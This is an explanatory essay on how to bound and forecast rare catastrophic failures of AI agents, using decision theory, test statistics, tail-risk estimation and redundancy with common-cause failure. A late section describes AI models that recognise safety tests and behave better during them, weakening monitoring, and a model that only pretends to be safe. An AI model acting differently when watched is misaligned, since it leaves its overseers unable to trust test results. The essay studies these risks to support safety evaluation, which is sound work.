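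Under this defence, the answer depends on how many bets a person considers at once. Thoma examines a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows the colleague's preferences. In one version, a single bet is worth -$25 and a hundred together are worth about $4,005. But people face risky choices all their lives. Someone who treats each as a single bet will refuse them all, while someone who sees them as one long series will accept nearly all of them. Thoma argues that a rational person should take the longer view, in which case Buchak's theory leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility theory.

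### When a failure ends the series

The colleague could lose a toss and still make the next one. Now suppose that each successful trial is worth 1, and that each trial has a probability p of an irrecoverable failure, which costs L and ends the series. A single trial has an expected value of:

v = (1 - p) - pL

Each later trial takes place only if all the earlier ones succeed. Every trial that takes place has the same expected value v, so the expected total for a series of up to n trials is:

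v × [1 + (1 - p) + (1 - p)^2 + ... + (1 - p)^(n-1)] = v × [1 - (1 - p)^n] / p

If the series goes on until it fails, the expected total is v/p, or:

(1 - p)/p - L

Here (1 - p)/p is the average number of successes before the first failure. The expected total is positive exactly when v is positive, that is, when p is below 1/(1 + L). The number of trials changes the size of the expected total but not its sign.

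The next table applies this to an agent with a one-in-a-million risk of irrecoverable failure on each task.

| Maximum number of tasks | Expected total if L = 500,000 | Expected total if L = 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | -1 |
| 1 million | 316,000 | -632,000 |
| No limit | 500,000 | -1 million |

If one failure does as much harm as two million successes do good, running the task once is a bad choice, and running it a million times is much worse.

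Even when the expected total is positive, the law of large numbers is much less reassuring if failures are irrecoverable. Suppose that L is 500,000. If failures are recoverable, the operator can expect about 100 of them over 100 million tasks and would lose overall only with about 200 or more, which is practically impossible. If the first failure is irrecoverable, the operator loses overall whenever it comes within the first 500,000 tasks. The chance of that is 39%, and planning a longer series does not reduce it.

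Dividing the tasks among more operators doesn't help either. If ten companies each run a tenth of the day's million tasks, each company's chance of causing a failure that day falls from 63% to under 10%. But if a failure would kill everyone, the public still faces a 63% chance of dying that day. An insurer can split the cost of a lost ship among a thousand owners, but people can't divide a death among themselves.

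The calculation assumes that every trial is alike. If the trials may share a flaw, repetition can turn a bad choice into a good one. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a flaw that always causes failure, a single trial is worth 0.99 - 2 = -1.01 if L is 200. Three trials are worth 2.97 - 2 = 0.97, because the operator takes the risk only once but gains from each success. This is a reason to accept the first trial only if the operator has good reason to think a flaw would show up immediately. If the flaw could stay hidden for a million trials, an early success is much weaker evidence that there is no flaw.

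### May people ignore very small chances?

If a loss is infinitely bad, the limit of 1/(1 + L) falls to zero, and no risk of it is acceptable. Smith points out in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* how demanding this is. Someone who thinks that no number of cured headaches could make up for a death could never drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the drive might kill somebody.

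Large finite losses cause problems too. Smith imagines a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets someone's wallet. If the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

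Others have proposed exact cutoffs. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, and his contemporary Condorcet proposed one in 144,768, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen. Monton leaves the cutoff largely to the individual.

Parfit (1984) argued against cutoffs in *Reasons and Persons*, where ignoring small chances is one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Parfit grants that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but argues that nuclear engineers should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Suppose they ignored it in 100 reactors with 1,000 components each, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. There would then be a catastrophe every ten days on average.

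Parfit's first point is about stakes: "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." Monton would reject this, since it seems to require giving the stranger the wallet. Parfit's second point, about repetition, is much harder to reject, because the overall chance is no longer small when someone takes a small chance a million times.

### Which risks belong together?

Suppose an operator ignores any risk below Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000. If an agent has a one-in-a-million risk of failure per task, the operator ignores the risk on every task. But the cumulative risk passes the cutoff after about a hundred tasks. An agent that does a million tasks a day reaches that point in about nine seconds, and its chance of failing at least once that day is 63%.

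The same problem can arise within a single choice. In an example from Smith, someone wants to drill into a wall that has a one-in-20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown asbestos. If they may ignore risks below one in 15,000, they may ignore each kind, but not the one-in-10,000 chance that the wall contains asbestos of either kind. Whether they may drill therefore depends on whether they assess the two kinds separately or together.

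Insisting on the most detailed description can make every outcome improbable, including the good ones. Pruss (2022) describes a game in which a player receives K dollars, where K is a random whole number between -1 and some very large number. If the top prize is a million dollars, the player wins about $500,000 on average and can lose at most $1. Yet each outcome has a probability of about one in a million, so a player who ignores such chances would ignore every outcome. The player could instead ignore outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the cutoff, but would then have to decide which to ignore first.

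Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the de minimis principle* that probability cutoffs have no place in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that a cutoff either lets people ignore things they clearly shouldn't or is impossible for ordinary people to apply. For example, if a person were certain to die in one of a million equally likely ways, each way could fall below the cutoff, and the death would drop out of the calculation.

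Risks spread over many people raise the same difficulty. As Kosonen notes in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, ignoring small chances for each individual may give a different result from ignoring them for the population. A one-in-ten-million risk of death is below either historical cutoff, but if eight billion people each face it, about 800 of them will die.

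Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive counts as abnormal because something would have to go wrong, such as a brake failure. But suppose someone draws a ticket from a barrel and will kill an innocent person if the marked ticket comes up. Drawing that ticket is as normal as drawing any other, so nobody may ignore the possibility. This approach handles the asbestos case better than a numerical cutoff does. It is less convincing for a long series of tasks, because a failure can be abnormal on each task and still happen on most days if there are enough tasks.

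Long series of choices are also a problem for people who never ignore small chances. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, on the website utilitarianism.net, describes a devil who visits someone with one year left to live. He makes a series of offers, and each seems like an improvement because it slightly lowers the chance of getting any more life but greatly increases the amount. If each offer cuts the current chance by a thousandth, someone who accepts 10,000 of them has exchanged a certain year for a 0.005% chance of an enormously long life.

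In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position: people can rationally hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most sweeping form of either view. This gives a cautious operator some freedom in how much weight to put on a remote catastrophe, but it doesn't let the operator treat a catastrophe as remote by assessing the risk of each task separately.

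An operator who still wants a cutoff could apply it to the whole series. For a million tasks a day over a year, Buffon's cutoff of one in 10,000 would require a risk of less than about one in 3.65 trillion per task. The operator would then have to justify ending the series after a year and leaving out other companies' agents. Adding up expected harm avoids this problem, because the sum is the same however the operator groups the tasks.

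## How can anyone show that the failure probability is small?

An operator who runs a million tasks a day for a year and wants to keep the total risk below Buffon's one in 10,000 needs a failure risk of less than one in 3.65 trillion per task. Demonstrating that by testing alone would require about 11 trillion tests in a row without a failure, which would take 30,000 years at a million tests a day.

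### What does a run without failures prove?

The figure of 11 trillion comes from a simple rule. Suppose that a system passes n independent trials without failing. Its failure probability p could still be above zero, but the larger p is, the less likely such a run would have been. The chance of no failures is (1 - p)^n. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance equal to 5%:

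(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. Since ln(1 - p) is very nearly -p when p is small:

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure probability p above 3/n would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests with n independent trials, so when a test has no failures, statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on p. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

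The bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. A perfect system and one that fails once in 100 million trials get the same bound if both pass 3 million trials. A system also has to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If its failure probability is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million trials. For a 95% chance, it needs a failure probability of about one in 58 million. A single failure in n trials, however, raises the bound only to about 4.7/n.

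The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions 1,000 times each and sees no failures in the million answers. If the model nearly always treats a given question the same way, the million answers count as only about 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure probability for a new question is then about one in 330, rather than one in 330,000.

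### Predicting the next run from the last one

Someone about to use a system may care less about p than about whether the system will get through the next month. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work this out for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. They use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If a system has run for a time T without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

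T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and a 9% chance of another 10,000. For a 95% chance of getting through its next period of use, a system needs a clean record 19 times as long as that period. For a 99.99% chance, which is Buffon's cutoff, the record has to be about 10,000 times as long. (This is shorter than the 30,000 years above because it averages over the possible failure rates instead of guarding against a high one.)

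The observer may have good reasons to be more optimistic than this, but then the confidence comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but is prepared to test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

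### Looking for a suspected flaw

Bayes' theorem is more encouraging when the worry is a specific shared flaw. Let f be the chance, before testing, that the system has the flaw, and let q be its failure probability on each trial if it does. Suppose that it never fails otherwise. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the flaw is there is:

f(1 - q)^n / [f(1 - q)^n + 1 - f]

The table starts from a 1% chance of a flaw.

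| Failure risk per trial if flawed | After 1,000 clean trials | After 100,000 | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.91% | 0.00005% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.91% | 0.00005% |
| Fails only outside tests | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If a flaw would cause one failure every N trials on average, about 10N trials without a failure all but rule it out, while fewer trials do very little to rule it out.

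The second row is the agent from the first section that may have a hidden flaw. After 100,000 clean tasks, its risk on the next task is about one in 22 billion. The 3/n rule gives a bound of only one in 33,000 from the same tests. The difference comes entirely from the operator's assumptions that there is only one possible flaw and that they know how often it would cause a failure. If the agent might also have a rarer flaw that nobody has thought of, the figure of one in 22 billion can't be relied on.

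### 114,000 years of testing

Engineers ran into these limits long before large AI models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Per hour, that is ten times stricter than the target for airliners. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The obvious test is to run several copies and wait for failures.

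| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. One failure gives only a very rough idea of the failure rate. For the 95% upper bound on that rate to be as low as required, ten copies would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing.

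Even the whole working life of an aircraft type may provide too few flight hours to show that catastrophic failures are as rare as one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours, while the 3/n rule requires 3 billion without a failure.

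Faster testing can help with programs that act infrequently. A flight control program reads new inputs about ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour mission, so its failure risk per input must be below one in 360 trillion to meet the mission target. A program that acts only once a day can meet the same target with a much higher risk per input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated, testers could expect to see the once-a-day program's first failure within 1.3 years. They did not think this would help with aircraft, because engineers can do little to slow a flight control program below about ten inputs a second. Even for slower programs, they considered the figure optimistic, because such programs usually do more work per input and testers must also check whether each answer was right.

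### Can debugging get there faster?

Programmers fix the faults that testing reveals, and statisticians can try to extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

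Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

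A fix may also introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one. To be confident that there is no new fault, testers need another long run without failures, so they face the original problem again. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large systems stop improving, because after enough fixes the next one is as likely to do harm as good.

Evidence other than testing also has limits. If all n of a company's earlier, similar systems met the standard, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next one only an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system falls short. Mathematical proof avoids the need for endless tests, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters. For a chatbot, there is no agreed formal description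 of a harmful answer. Engineers also can't simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs to find the chance that they all fail together, because such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could show that complex software had such a small failure probability before it had seen very extensive use. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be that reliable. The UK nuclear guidelines of the time followed this approach and did not allow claims that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

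### What changes when tests are cheap?

AI developers can run far more tests than the makers of flight computers could. If a test takes a minute, a thousand copies of a model can run 3 million tests in about two days. If no test fails, that is enough to bound the failure probability at one in a million. A bound of one in a billion would take a thousand copies almost six years, or a hundred thousand copies three weeks.

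At this scale, another AI model usually has to check the results. If that model misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 tests, people have to review 300 false alarms in a run of 3 million.

Running more tests also won't help much if they cover the wrong conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend focusing tests on conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, such as corrupted memory, failing tools and web pages that contain traps. This finds flaws much faster than random testing, but it doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use unless the tester also knows how often those conditions arise.

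### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The 3/n rule treats every passed test alike. But a model that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of answering a query badly came much closer to failing than one whose chance was one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues use this extra information to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in the tests themselves. They call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

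1. Collect a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one. Testers can do this by sampling many answers, or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
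5. Extend the line to rarer queries, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the extreme tail follows one of a few standard shapes, one of which is a straight line on this plot.

For example, suppose that the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

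| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but the forecast would still predict some at a million queries.

To estimate the chance of at least one bad answer in n queries, Jones and colleagues draw n elicitation probabilities, taking the ordinary ones from the tests and the extreme ones from the forecast. They then put these into the formula for unequal risks from the first section, 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_n). The result, which they call the aggregate risk, can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

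They tried the method on Claude models, mostly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. Forecasts of the aggregate risk based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

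The forecasts underestimated the risk of the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error for a high-stakes system, so anyone who uses such a forecast should leave a wide margin. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, into a range where nobody has checked it.

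### Measuring one query's risk

In practice, the second step is the weak point, because estimating a small elicitation probability can take thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single answer can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most cautious model, the share rose from 0.3% to about 18%.

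Angell and colleagues then used a method called importance sampling to make these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They built an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collected answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's risk is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled the original directly would need 10,000 answers to expect one harmful answer, but Angell and colleagues could estimate risks of this size from about 500.

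These estimates showed that a reassuring result can depend on a request's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, but a rewording of it had a 19% chance. Testing only the original wording would have been almost useless for predicting what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests, however, predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

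Importance sampling needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, so they do not show how well the method works for agents on long tasks.

A more ambitious idea is to estimate the risk without finding any bad answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 features inside a model to be active at the same time. If each is active on one input in a hundred, and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10^-40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if some common cause sometimes activates all 20 together, the true chance could be as high as one in a hundred. The researchers hope to account for such dependence by modelling how activity passes from layer to layer, though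 in the experiments they describe, their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

### Right once or right every time

A more basic limitation of most published test scores is that they report how often a model succeeds on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on all four tries, across repeated runs and close variants.

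Compounding explains most of this drop. If tries succeed independently, a model that is right 96% of the time gets four in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. The five models got at least one try right in every family, so their failures look more like random errors that can occur on any try than fixed gaps in ability. That is worse for anyone who plans to repeat a task many times. Even a perfect score would prove little about rare failures, since 544 correct answers would only put an upper bound of about one in 180 on the failure rate.

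In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks, five times per task. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks involved web research and working with files, and the other simulated customer service. They measured consistency by averaging (2s - 1)^2 over all tasks, where s is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

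Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different consistency scores. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1, while one with an 80% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.36 in the long run. If an operator picks a task at random and runs it five times, the first agent succeeds every time with probability 80%, and the second with probability 33%. The first is also far easier to test, because one run of a task shows whether the next will succeed.

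Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, even after turning off deliberate randomness where they could. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models did improve on harm, breaking the rules of the customer service tasks much less often.

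Five runs per task are enough to expose an inconsistent agent but too few to show that an agent is dependable. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, the exact version of the 3/n rule still allows a failure probability of up to 45%.

### When old evidence expires

All of these methods assume that the system and its use stay as they were in the tests. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source and leave changes in use to later work. They note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

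The system changes too. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, developers should retest whatever the change could affect. Under the same rule, every change that a self-modifying AI keeps would count as a repair that needs fresh approval. With a billion changes, that would be hopeless unless each check were very quick. Quick checking is one attraction of the proofs that Yudkowsky wanted.

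Frequent updates limit what a good record can prove. If a developer replaces an agent every three months and the agent handles a million tasks a day, each version completes about 91 million tasks, so even a perfect record can't push the upper bound on its failure probability below about one in 30 million. A chatbot with a billion queries a day produces evidence a thousand times faster. But its users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates, and learning from a failure afterwards doesn't help if the failure is irrecoverable.

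Old evidence can keep some of its value after an update. If the change is small and its effects are well understood, the earlier record is a reason to expect similar behaviour. But developers of large AI models can seldom predict how a round of training will affect behaviour it was not meant to change, so they have little basis for deciding how much of the record still applies.

### Models that recognise a test

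An AI model, unlike an aircraft's software, might recognize a test and behave better during it than in real use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in the data or in the responses of simulated tools can reveal a test.

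Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. A million clean tests then provide only as much evidence as 10,000 tests it doesn't recognise, and the upper bound on its failure risk in real use rises from one in 330,000 to one in 3,300. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. The last row of the table of suspected flaws shows this case, where the chance of a flaw stays at 1% however long testing continues.

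Developers can make tests more realistic or monitor what models do in real use, but monitoring may be getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

The Alignment Research Center describes a possible way to catch a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, even if only once in a trillion tests, and attempt a catastrophic act. Ordinary testing would never find so rare a mistake. But a harmless model would be far less likely to attempt a complicated catastrophic act by accident, so even crude estimates of the two probabilities could distinguish the models. Researchers would need a method for estimating probabilities as small as one in a trillion and a way to recognise a proposed catastrophic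 act. The Center says it does not yet know how to build a good enough detector for such acts.

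## How much safety does redundancy add when parts can fail together?

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that a system almost never fails from billions of tests to a few thousand per part, as long as the parts fail independently. For example, if a system has three parts that can each do the whole job, and each fails independently on one trial in a thousand, all three fail together on only one trial in a billion.

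### Spares and votes

Suppose a system has n parts and needs only one of them to work. If each part fails independently with probability p, then:

chance that all n parts fail = p^n

This suits generators, where any one can carry the load. It doesn't suit computers that calculate an answer, because if two computers disagree, their disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Engineers therefore often use three and follow the majority. The vote goes wrong if exactly two parts fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

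3p²(1 - p) + p³ = 3p² - 2p³

If each part fails on one trial in a thousand, the majority fails on about three in a million. Butler and Finelli give the example of three programs that each fail on one run in a million. If the programs run once a second, each has a 0.36% chance of failing within an hour, while the majority's chance is about one in 93 million.

Voting can also reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose a detector misses one danger in a thousand and raises a false alarm on one normal trial in a thousand. If either of two such detectors can stop the system, the chance of missing a danger falls to one in a million, but the false alarm rate doubles. With a majority vote among three, both error rates fall to about three in a million.

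Voting helps only if the parts are right more than half the time. If each part is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Even good parts can become this unreliable on a long mission if nobody can repair them.

### When one cause strikes every part

Parts may share a power supply, a flooded basement, a careless mechanic or a mistake in their design. A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts from one such cause. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that strike every part at once, and that the rest are independent. If there are two parts and the system needs only one, then:

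chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 - β)p]²

Suppose each of two parts fails on one trial in a thousand, and 5% of those failures are shared. Shared causes then make both parts fail on 50 trials in a million, and independent failures add about one more. Both parts therefore fail on about 51 trials in a million, compared with one in a million if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures that strike every part | Two parts | Three parts |
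|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

If 5% of failures are shared (β = 0.05), a second part makes the system about 20 times safer, but a third adds almost nothing. The system can't be more than 1/β times safer than a single part, however many parts it has. After the second part, engineers usually gain more by removing shared causes, for example by giving each part its own power supply, than by adding more parts.

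Measuring β takes a lot of testing too. To show that it is below 0.1%, engineers would need to see about 3,000 failures of a part, none of them shared. If the part fails on one trial in a thousand, that takes 3 million trials. But those trials would also show, without the model, that joint failures are rarer than one in a million. The model saves testing only if engineers can take β from experience with similar equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, warn that the rules of thumb used in other areas of engineering have no basis in software.

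Assuming that parts fail independently can be badly misleading. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Someone who then concluded that the programs were independent would estimate that a system that votes among three of them would fail three times in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low.

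### Two copies of the same mistake

Copying a part protects against wear, because two copies rarely wear out at the same moment. It protects much less against a design fault, because every copy has the fault and an input that makes one fail will usually make the others fail too.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its two units for measuring movement, one active and one running as a backup, had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the backup failed first, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

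Both units shut down when they failed to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, which never produced such a large number in this phase of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

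For this fault, β was effectively 100%. The Inquiry Board criticised a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the rocket's development. The designers had made each unit shut down after any error because they expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which would probably leave the other unit working. In this case, the hardware of both units was healthy.

Copies can still help with some design faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many occurred only in particular internal states that the two machines did not reach together. On Ariane 5, however, both units were measuring the same motion, so the backup also reached the value that caused the failure.

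### Twenty-seven programs for one job

If copies share their design faults, one remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job and the programs vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that they had good reason to trust.

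The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average one failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. The two programs failed together 325 times, compared with about twice if their failures had been independent.

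About half the faults affected more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. According to the original paper, the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment covered a single problem, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. However, the student with the most real-time programming experience also made several of the shared mistakes,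 and Butler and Finelli report that later experiments confirmed the main finding.

### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that programs can fail together even if the teams that write them never communicate. Among all the programs that different teams might write for a job, θ(x) is the share that would fail on input x, so θ is higher for harder inputs.

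Now choose two programs separately at random. For a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and since the choices are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Let E stand for the average over all the inputs that the programs will meet. A single program then fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] - E[θ]². Therefore:

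chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, E[θ]², would be the chance of a joint failure if the programs failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least that common on average. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1% causes one program in ten to fail. The average program then fails on one input in a thousand. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the second program has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. The argument doesn't depend on people having written the programs, so it also applies to AI models that tend to fail on the same inputs.

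Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect of voting for a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would cut the risk more than 100,000-fold. With some inputs harder than others, the gain was only about 100-fold, and getting the risk below one in a billion took 17 programs instead of five.

If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, which could happen if most programmers share a misconception, adding more voters makes failure on that input more likely. If no input makes more than half of the programs fail, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

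The formula describes the average pair. Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures* that a particular pair may share none of its failures or all of them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one program from Irvine failed 92 times, but never on the same input as any program from Virginia. Another Irvine program failed 97 times, and a single Virginia program also failed on 94 of those inputs.

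### Choosing parts that find different things hard

If two teams use different methods, they may find different inputs hard. Let θ_A be the difficulty of an input for programs written with method A, and θ_B its difficulty for programs written with method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to struggle with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens if one method tends to do well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, used this more general model to show that using different methods can reduce joint failures. In principle, a pair of programs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were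 independent.

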